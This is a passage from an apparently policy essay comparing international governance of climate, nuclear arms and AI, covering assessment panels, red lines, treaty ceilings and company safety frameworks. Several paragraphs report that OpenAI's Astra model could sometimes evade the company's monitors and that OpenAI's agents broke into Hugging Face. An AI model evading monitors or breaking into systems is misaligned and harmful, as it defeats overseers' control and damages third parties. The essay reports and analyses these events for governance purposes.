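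The IPCC's rules allow unpublished material if experts and reviewers can see it and the authors justify using it. Under the same rule, an AI panel could use a developer's confidential test results only if the developer opened them to reviewers. The reviewers could agree to keep the results secret, but then nobody else could check the finding, and readers would have to trust the reviewers. The International AI Safety Report uses only published sources. Since AI researchers often publish without waiting for peer review, its writers judge a source by its originality, its influence and how openly it describes its methods and limitations. The report is therefore more current than one limited to peer-reviewed work, but it leaves out whatever companies choose not to publish.

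Admitting company evidence also creates a conflict of interest. Tucker and colleagues argue that the UN panel warns against developers testing their own models, yet relies on evidence from developers and groups close to them. They are partly right. One of their examples is the panel's use of scores on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, to show how fast AI is improving. OpenAI paid for the test's development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. But their other example, an estimate of how quickly AI agents are learning to complete longer tasks, comes from METR, a non-profit research group that tests companies' models and does not develop its own.

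The closest precedent is the UN's radiation committee. The General Assembly set it up in 1955, when the countries testing nuclear weapons held much of the information about fallout. It gave the committee the job of collecting and assessing measurements that governments supplied, and kept it separate from the bodies that make rules. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a UN University paper by Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), credits this separation with preserving the committee's neutrality. But the committee's members represent states, which could order their own agencies to provide data, whereas the AI panel's members represent only themselves, and the resolution gives them no right to demand anything from a company.

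Velasco and colleagues recommend that panels use private-sector knowledge while avoiding conflicts of interest, include social science and local knowledge, and find new ways to handle the growing volume of research. The first recommendation is the hardest to carry out, because the people who know most about frontier models usually work, or used to work, for the companies that develop them. For example, Silvio Savarese, a member of the UN panel, has been chief scientist at the software company Salesforce. Excluding such people would make a panel more independent but less well informed. Companies could instead brief a panel without writing its conclusions.

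### One assessment or several

Pouget and colleagues argued in 2024 that no single body could assess AI's risks well. Countries that mainly want the benefits of AI would not support a report about its dangers alone, but a broader report would take longer and give governments more to argue about. Involving officials would win their support but slow the scientists down. They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, written jointly by scientists and governments on the IPCC's model. Independent scientists would produce a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI, perhaps under the OECD, the International Science Council or the network of national AI safety institutes.

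The UN set up a panel of independent scientists that reports every year, almost the opposite of what they had recommended. They had warned that such a body might dilute the discussion of risk and go without the political support that comes from involving governments. The discussion of risk has not been diluted so far, since Tucker and colleagues complain that the panel's report gives catastrophic risk too much prominence. The worry about political support looks better founded. But the American delegate objected to international authority over AI in general, so line-by-line approval might not have brought the United States in. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had suggested a compromise, with a council of 40 states alongside a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts.

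The two existing assessments are less separate than the Carnegie plan proposed. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel's report cites the International AI Safety Report as a source. Agreement between them is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent teams.

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, wants a different body to take charge. He wrote before the UN set up its panel. NeurIPS is the largest machine learning conference, with more than 16,000 in-person attendees in 2024. Bommasani distinguishes collecting evidence from forming a consensus, in which scientists argue until they find out what they agree on. He thinks the International AI Safety Report collects evidence well, but that no institution forms a consensus. He proposes that NeurIPS try to do so on a small scale, with open debate and room for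 dissent, and does not expect researchers to agree on everything.

Bommasani considers a process legitimate if it is open to scientists and reflects their expertise. Cash and his colleagues would also ask whether governments and the public thought it fair, and NeurIPS gives neither group a formal role. Bommasani acknowledges that the AI industry funds much of the conference and is well represented among its leaders and participants, but believes the conference can manage these conflicts as it does when reviewing papers. That would be harder than having a reviewer step aside from one paper, because many attendees work for companies with a stake in almost any AI rule.

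He also warns that parallel efforts to form a consensus can fragment it, which conflicts with the Carnegie plan. If two bodies answer the same question differently, each government can cite the answer it prefers. This danger is smaller if the bodies divide the subject between them. For example, NeurIPS might settle which tests of dangerous capabilities are reliable, and an international panel might explain what the results mean for governments.

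### Whether consensus understates or exaggerates danger

Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They argued that scientists value restraint and fear looking alarmist, so they demand more evidence for a frightening result than for a reassuring one. Sea level is the clearest example. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century but left out rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets, because scientists did not agree on how to estimate them. In 2021 its upper figure was about a metre. Brysse and colleagues also found predictions that were too high, but fewer than were too low.

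The Competitive Enterprise Institute makes the opposite charge, reporting criticism that the IPCC emphasises risks, plays down uncertainty and good news, and pressures scientists to conform. It adds that governments can fill the author teams with people who share their views. The strongest evidence for exaggeration is the mistaken claim in the IPCC's 2007 report that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim came from an environmental group's publication, which had taken it from a magazine, and IPCC authors did not deal adequately with reviewers' doubts. The IPCC withdrew it in 2010 and adopted a formal procedure for correcting errors. Further evidence is that warming since 1990 has been at the low end of the IPCC's first projection.

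Governments nominate authors, but the bureaus make the final choice and any expert can submit comments, which limits governments' ability to stack the teams. The charge of conformity is harder to dismiss, but it does not establish that the IPCC exaggerates, since Brysse and colleagues find that scientists' habits of caution push them toward understatement. The IPCC has made mistakes in both directions, and the examples in Brysse and colleagues' paper suggest that understatement is more common in the physical science.

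Both complaints have already arisen over AI. Ireland's dissent and the objections of Tucker and colleagues suggest exaggeration, while Pouget and colleagues fear that governments would water down estimates of future danger. There is some evidence that experts have underestimated what AI will be able to do. The UN panel notes that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad much earlier than many experts had predicted. This does not show that experts underestimated AI's danger, which also depends on safeguards and on how people use it. But a panel could attach likelihoods to forecasts of specific abilities, such as which security tests a model will pass within a year, and outsiders could then count how often it predicted too much or too little.

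## Warming limits, warhead ceilings and capability red lines

Governments that agree about a danger still have to agree on a limit. The evidence seldom points to a single limit, so they often settle on a number or line that stands out for some other reason. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such choices in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two had arranged nothing and could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Each person expected the other to think of the station, though it has no special merit as a meeting place. Schelling called such a solution a focal point.

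A limit makes a good focal point if it is simple, all parties know that the others have noticed it, and nobody can shift it in small steps. Two armies that halt at a river both know what crossing it would mean. If they halt in an open field, either can advance fifty metres, claim that nothing has changed, and do it again.

### No use, and no more than 2,400

The clearest limit on nuclear weapons is the one against using any at all. Nobody has used one in war since August 1945, although the physical difference from other weapons can be small. In the early 1960s the US Army deployed a warhead with the force of 10 to 20 tons of TNT, at most a few times that of the largest conventional bombs of the Second World War. Eisenhower said in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on military targets, just as one would use a bullet. Schelling thought the limit held because "none" needs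 no definition. A rule that allowed only small weapons would require the two sides to agree on size, target and place in the middle of a war.

Numerical ceilings need more bargaining. In November 1974 President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed in Vladivostok to limit each country to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers. Up to 1,320 of the missiles could carry several warheads each. The SALT agreement two years earlier had left the Soviet Union with more missile launchers than the United States, and Congress had asked that no later treaty set a lower limit for the United States. Equal limits were therefore the obvious choice. The figure of 2,400 was close to what both countries already had, and no analysis had shown that it was safer than 2,300.

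The two sides had equal totals but unequal forces, since Soviet missiles were larger and the Americans had more warheads. The equal ceiling was a focal point that settled the principle, but negotiators still had to define which weapons it covered. The two governments argued for years over whether to count the Soviet Backfire bomber and American cruise missiles. They kept the equal ceiling in the SALT II treaty of 1979, with a later cut to 2,250.

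### How 2°C and 1.5°C became targets

The 2°C limit began as a rough comparison with past climate. In the 1970s the economist William Nordhaus pointed out that warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take the climate outside its range over the past several hundred thousand years. In 1995 the German government's advisory council on global change used similar reasoning to propose a limit of about 2°C above pre-industrial levels, and European environment ministers adopted it in 1996. The comparison gave a reason to worry about warming of that order but not to choose 2°C over 1.8 or 2.3°C, and most kinds of climate damage grow steadily with temperature.

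More governments adopted the 2°C limit in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, which refers to "the scientific view" that warming should stay below that level, although the IPCC had never recommended a limit. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) that negotiators may have wanted the threshold to come from science because a political one would not have been credible.

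The 1.5°C limit owes more to diplomacy. Low-lying island states, some of which could lose much of their land to the sea, campaigned for it at Copenhagen, and a year later governments agreed to consider it. In 2015 an expert review for the climate convention concluded that 2°C was not a safe level. The Paris Agreement then committed governments to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. They asked the IPCC to study the lower limit only after they had adopted it as a goal. The IPCC's 2018 report found that warm-water coral reefs would decline by a further 70 to 90 per cent at 1.5°C and by more than 99 per cent at 2°C.

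According to the World Meteorological Organization, 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than the late nineteenth century, at about 1.55°C. The 1.5°C limit refers to an average over decades, so that one year did not breach it. The long-term average was about 1.4°C at the end of 2025, and the UN Environment Programme expects it to pass 1.5°C within a decade.

A launcher ceiling limits something that each government controls, and satellites can show who has exceeded it. No government controls the global temperature or can exceed the 1.5°C warming limit alone. That limit gave every country the same goal but did not specify how much each had to cut its emissions.

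### What happens when nobody knows where the danger starts

The economists Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether a shared danger can make a group keep its promises when no one enforces them. At the University of Magdeburg in Germany, they put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could give up to 20 poker chips to a common project. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip given earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group gave fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15.

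The students first proposed a group total and pledged their own contributions. They saw one another's proposals and pledges, which were not binding, and then decided privately how much to give. The instructions did not mention the climate. Ten groups knew both the threshold and the loss. For the other groups, a computerised wheel would choose the threshold, the loss or both at the end of the game.

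| What the students did not know | Groups that avoided the loss | Average number of chips given |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: threshold of 150, loss of €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| The loss, between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| The threshold, between 100 and 200 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 80 |

When the students knew the threshold, 15 chips each was the focal point, and at least half of them gave exactly that. In each of the two groups that failed, one member gave far less than pledged. When they did not know the threshold, the students proposed higher totals, averaging 166 chips, and pledged about 16 each, but gave about eight. Many said afterwards that they had used their proposals to encourage others.

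The difference comes from how much a student stands to lose by keeping one chip. Giving an expensive chip costs a student €1 and returns €0.05, so keeping it saves €0.95. If the group has exactly 150 chips and everyone knows that it needs 150, a student who keeps one back loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 and the group has 200, keeping one back adds one percentage point to the chance of losing €15, which costs €0.15 on average. Every student therefore does better to keep the chip.

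In general, keeping a chip pays if the loss divided by the width of the range is less than €0.95. With a loss of €15, cooperation should therefore fail once the range is wider than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction on five ranges, with ten groups for each. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four groups guaranteed that they would avoid the loss and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of doing so. When it lay between 140 and 160, no group avoided the loss. Better science would therefore have to narrow the uncertainty a great deal to change anyone's behaviour.

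In theory, as Barrett puts it in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, "nature herself enforces an agreement" when the threshold is known. Governments negotiating over AI cannot count on that. They also know less than the students whose groups failed. The students knew that the threshold lay between 100 and 200, that every point in that range was equally likely, and that every chip counted the same. Nobody can give a range for the amount of training compute or the level of capability at which people would lose control of an AI system, or show that a single such point exists.

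The formula also implies that if the possible loss had been €95 or more instead of €15, giving the full amount would have been worthwhile even for a threshold between 100 and 200, provided the others gave theirs. Enough fear of an AI catastrophe could therefore support restraint here too, as it can between two rivals, though the experiments did not test losses that large.

Unlike governments, students who play one game for a few euros cannot renegotiate or punish a cheat. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore recommend penalties that do not depend on nature, such as the trade restrictions that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, places on countries outside it. The nuclear line works similarly. A very small nuclear weapon might do little more damage than a conventional one, but the response a government would face from others deters it from using one. An AI line could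 also hold without marking a natural threshold, but only if other parties could see a breach and were willing to respond.

### Candidate lines for AI

A figure for training compute comes closest to the Vladivostok ceiling because it is a number that developers control and know before the model exists. Legislators have already picked round numbers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, while California's law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶. Like the 2°C limit, neither figure marks a known danger. The larger difficulty is that better algorithms reduce the operations needed for a given ability, so legislators would have to keep lowering the figure, and each revision would reopen the bargaining. Both laws also use their figures to decide which developers have extra duties, not to cap training.

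Scientists have tried to draw lines around abilities. In March 2024, 24 experts met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. They included Yoshua Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do or be able to do:

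- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- "unduly" increase its own power and influence
- "substantially" help people to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause "serious" financial losses or equivalent harm
- "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of these lines

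The rule on copying is the most promising focal point because a system either copied itself without approval or did not. The rule's other half is vaguer, since engineers already use AI to help build its successors and "assistance" covers a wide range of human involvement. The remaining rules depend on words such as "substantially", which two governments could read differently in good faith. The signatories proposed two measures that would help. Governments would register training runs above a threshold of compute or capability, and countries would have to pass an international audit against common standards to gain access to global markets, a condition similar to the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions.

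In September 2025 two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. They want governments to agree on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. The campaign endorses no particular line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This made the call easier to sign, but a red line has to be specific to serve as a focal point.

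The organisers give examples, some much more precise than others. A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons resembles the norm against using them, because any delegation would break it. The United States and China have already accepted the principle. Another example would prohibit finding and exploiting software flaws in a way that "systematically outpaces" defenders' repairs. This limit depends on how fast defenders work, so it would shift whenever their methods changed.

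Governments also mean different things by "red lines". Ji reports in *Job fears, security risks spark call for Chinese government 'red lines'* that advisers to the Chinese government have called for them against threats to jobs and data security. Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, finds that countries disagree sharply about AI's risks, especially rich countries with poor ones.

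The appeal has gained support at the UN but is about to miss its deadline. In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres was still urging member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

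### OpenAI reaches its own line

Leading developers have meanwhile written their own thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, they pledged to define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. OpenAI had published its first thresholds in December 2023, in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. Under the framework, the company could release a model only if it rated the risk remaining after safeguards as "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if the rating was "high" or lower.

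The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* kept two levels, High and Critical. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one. An internal group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject. The organisers of the Global Call quote a stricter passage, under which OpenAI would "halt further development" of a model at the Critical cyber level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

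A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a two-week pause in some training and a hold on its largest planned run.

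On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra its first model at the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI had restarted the large training run on 28 August, and it judged that its safeguards now allowed a release. Astra went on general release on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities, and defenders were to get wider access later.

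The threshold led to public warnings, delays, tighter security and restricted access, some of which OpenAI might have skipped without it. It is hard to say how much of the delay the threshold caused, because the two-week pause was a response to an attack in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reaching the threshold did not stop the release, which OpenAI's rule allowed if the safeguards were good enough.

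OpenAI also judged the safeguards. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. Other filters therefore have to catch about one attempt in twelve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor and that the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. Outsiders could reasonably disagree about whether these safeguards were enough, because "sufficiently minimize" is too vague to settle the question.

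### Whether a company's own line can coordinate others

The Vladivostok ceiling worked as a focal point partly because both sides counted launchers in the same units. AI developers have no common unit for measuring capabilities. The organisers of the Global Call think companies need to harmonise their definitions of critical abilities. Until they do, another developer's model could match Astra without crossing any of that developer's own red lines. Competitors learned about Astra only because OpenAI announced its own result.

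The incentives are also poor, because a developer that tests thoroughly and declares a dangerous result may have to delay its product, while one that tests carelessly can release on time. However, declaring a danger also advertises how capable a model is, which may attract customers and investors. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that the overall risk does not rise. A company that keeps its red line only while others keep theirs is in an assurance game, and private definitions make it hard to know whether they are.

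OpenAI is rewriting the framework because its models are approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new version may well be stricter, since the company says it needs safeguards beyond those in the old one. But rivals cannot form stable expectations around a threshold that a company can change once its own models reach it.

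Common tests would solve part of the problem. On 24 November, Guterres asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to evaluate and verify its risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). If several developers had to run the same cyber test, and an outside body published the results, each would know how the others' models performed. Testers would still have to replace the test often. Astra scored 100 per cent on one public benchmark, and OpenAI had to build a new one from recently disclosed flaws because the model might have seen older ones in training.

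Violations of red lines on conduct are easier to detect than violations of red lines on capability. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives breaking into computer systems as an example of something AI systems must never do, and a victim can detect a break-in without access to the model. OpenAI's agents crossed that line at Hugging Face. Governments and developers had not agreed beforehand on how to respond to a violation, so OpenAI decided on its own which training to pause and when to resume it.

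## Binding ceilings and national or company pledges

Governments and companies can commit to a limit in two main ways. Under a binding ceiling, the parties negotiate a number that each is legally bound not to exceed. Under pledge-and-review, each party sets its own target and reports on it, and others review its progress. The nuclear powers chose ceilings, while climate negotiators tried ceilings and then switched to pledges. AI developers have mostly made pledges, and some legislators have begun to attach legal duties to those pledges.

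### What an arms ceiling contains

Each of the main treaties on long-range nuclear weapons combined a number with a unit to count, a duration and a right to leave.

| Agreement | Limits | Duration | Notice for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT interim agreement, 1972 | 1,710 American and 2,358 Soviet launchers for long-range missiles | Five years | Six months |
| START, 1991 | 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads for each side | 15 years, renewable | Six months |
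| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not, for each side | Ten years, with one extension of up to five | Three months |

What an agreement counted mattered as much as the limit it set. SALT counted launchers, which satellites could see, but not warheads, so both sides fitted their missiles with several warheads each. START also counted warheads, by assigning a fixed number to each type of missile. New START counted the warheads on each deployed missile but counted a bomber as one warhead, although a B-52 can carry up to 20 cruise missiles. A side could therefore have more warheads for its deployed forces than the limit of 1,550 without breaking the treaty. None of the three agreements limited short-range weapons or the number of warheads in storage.

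A party could withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. It judged this for itself and only had to give notice and a reason. The United States withdrew in this way from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019. Russia suspended New START in 2023, although the treaty did not provide for suspension.

A government is more likely to sign a binding ceiling if it can later withdraw, and a required notice period gives the other side time to react. How much time it needs depends on the weapon. A new missile submarine takes years to build, but either side could have moved stored warheads onto existing missiles much sooner. An AI treaty would need a notice period longer than a training run, or a party could announce its withdrawal and finish a forbidden model before its rivals had begun to respond.

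### From Kyoto to Paris

Under the Kyoto Protocol, industrialised countries promised to bring their emissions between 2008 and 2012 to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level on average. Each had its own target, with the European Union required to cut by 8 per cent and Japan by 6, while Australia could emit 8 per cent more. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a further 30 per cent as a penalty.

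Developing countries had no targets under the Kyoto Protocol. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement of that kind five months before the Kyoto conference. China overtook the United States as the largest emitter in about 2006. Canada, whose emissions had risen far above its target, gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011 and had left before reviewers could have declared a breach. Japan and Russia refused targets for a second period. The countries that accepted them produced only about 15 per cent of the world's emissions, and the amendment containing the targets took effect on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

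In 2009, governments tried and failed to agree at Copenhagen on a broader successor to the Kyoto Protocol. Many of them instead wrote down what they intended to do, and the Paris Agreement formalized this practice. Pledges also suited American negotiators, who needed an agreement the president could join without Senate approval. In the last hours of the Paris conference, they noticed that the draft said rich countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets, and insisted on changing the word to "should".

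Every party to the Paris Agreement must submit a national contribution every five years, and each is supposed to go further than the last. Parties must also take measures toward their targets, but they have no legal duty to reach them. Since 2024, they have had to report on their measures every two years. Technical experts review the reports, and other governments can then ask questions. Every five years, starting in 2023, a global stocktake compares the parties' combined effort with the temperature goal, but it does not assess individual countries. A compliance committee may help a party that falls behind but cannot punish it. A party can leave with a year's notice and without giving a reason. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

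### Depth, breadth and compliance

In 1996, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom defined the depth of a treaty as how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. What a treaty achieves depends on its depth, on how many states join and on how far they comply. For example, a climate treaty that required its members to cut emissions by 20 per cent below what they would otherwise emit would reduce the world's emissions by 3 per cent if its members produced 15 per cent of the total and all complied. If countries with 95 per cent of emissions instead pledged to cut by 5 per cent and delivered two-thirds of that, the world's emissions would fall by about 3.2 per cent.

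It is hard to improve a treaty's depth, participation or compliance without losing some of the others. Deeper cuts give states more reason to stay out or to cheat, and harsher penalties for cheating make joining less attractive. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett argued that a treaty has to deter states from staying out as well as from breaking their promises. Kyoto penalized only broken promises, and its penalty was weak because an offender could avoid it by refusing the next target. Barrett expected treaties without something like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions to achieve either deep cuts by few states or shallow cuts by many. Downs and his co-authors pointed out that a high rate of compliance is poor evidence of success, because states may have promised only what they would have done anyway.

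David Victor, an American political scientist, argued in *Global Warming Gridlock* (2011) that governments control their policies but not their emissions, which also depend on economic growth and fuel prices, so they cannot know in advance what cuts they will achieve. A government that faces a legal duty will therefore promise only what it is sure it can deliver, while a non-binding pledge lets it aim higher and find out what works. In 1987, for example, ministers from North Sea countries promised, without a treaty, to halve the flow of nutrients and dangerous substances into the sea by 1995. Victor also favoured starting with small groups of important countries and reviewing their policies in detail.

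Arms control avoided much of this problem because it had only two parties, each of which could answer a breach by building more weapons. But the treaties did not bind other countries, and American officials cited China's growing stock of medium-range missiles when they left the INF Treaty. An AI agreement could also have just two parties, since two governments could cover nearly all frontier developers. A deep commitment should therefore be easier to reach than in climate policy, provided that both governments want one.

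### The Seoul pledges

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The framework was to set out the company's thresholds for intolerable risk and its plans for staying below them. According to AGORA's copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories also undertook "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below their thresholds. The commitments were demanding as written, but each company set its own thresholds and could change its approach if it publicly explained why.

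Shortly after the deadline passed, The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, found that ten of the original 16 signatories had not met every part of the commitment. It gave none of them a grade above B−. By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), 12 companies had published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The other eight signatories were Mistral AI, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, IBM, Samsung and three Chinese companies, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its own devices. The Chinese signatures broadened the pledge, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*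 (2025) notes that none of the three companies had kept it.

The published frameworks vary in depth. METR found that nine of the 12 set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could close much of the gap by adopting measures that at least one competitor had already promised.

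These scores measure what the companies promise in their documents, not what they do, and the benchmark comes from the researchers' own organisation, SaferAI. The researchers' criticism of the wording does not depend on the scoring. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, without making clear who would decide. Several measure their risk against that of competitors, which would let the whole industry lower its standards together.

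### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic had gone furthest. From 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to stop developing or releasing more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. A new version, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The July revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

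The policy now separates what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its current protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, and publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Security strong enough to stop theft by the most capable states is only a recommendation. Anthropic describes the further goals in its public roadmap as "not hard commitments".

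Two further promises depend on competitors and apply only to models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it loses its significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained these risks, it will match their precautions, and delay if necessary. But the second promise takes effect only if Anthropic can find out how safe competitors' models are, and no institution now collects that evidence.

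Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points to a footnote that would have let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since that would have triggered expensive measures or a pause. Williams and Freund prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company would not keep. They also worry that other developers will weaken their commitments as Anthropic did, but without adopting the new reports.

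In November 2026, Anthropic postponed training its next model until January, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the delay of at least six weeks is substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. It shows that a company can hold back without having promised to. But competitors had no reason to expect the delay and could not have planned around it, so it does less than a commitment would to persuade them to slow down too.

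### Duties in law

California was the first American state to make such frameworks a legal duty. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies most strictly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above its compute threshold. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. They must also report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, contains similar duties, with fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

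California requires developers to keep their promises but largely lets them choose what to promise, which is the situation Victor warned about. A developer that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to write a modest one. Anthropic now has a framework for its statutory duties that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger TheZvi recounts that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, calls the statutory framework weaker and says it has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. There are ordinary legal reasons to keep the two documents separate, such as differing definitions of catastrophic risk. Congress could also override the state laws. TheZvi reports that a draft bill by Anthropic, which leaked in 2026, would have displaced much state law.

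The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright. If a model exceeds the Act's threshold for systemic risk, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, testing a model itself and, if necessary, ordering its withdrawal from the European market. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which asks them to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. A developer may still train a model of any size if it manages the risks.

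| Commitment | Who sets the limit | Legal duty | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START | Both parties together | To stay below the ceiling | The other party | The other party may leave and build up |
| Paris Agreement | Each government | To pledge, act and report | Expert reviewers | None |
| Seoul commitments | Each company | None | Watchdog groups, from public documents | Damage to reputation |
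| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | None | Anthropic, and outside reviewers in some cases | Damage to reputation |
| California's SB 53 | Each developer | To follow its own framework | The state's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | EU law sets the duties, developers the risk levels | To assess and reduce risks | The European Commission | Up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |

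### A ceiling on training compute

No AI commitment yet resembles New START's warhead limit. The usual proposal is a cap on training compute, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) defends as an imperfect but practical stand-in for risk. The operations used in training are easy to count in advance, and capping them also holds back abilities that nobody predicted, including dangerous ones that testers would not think to look for.

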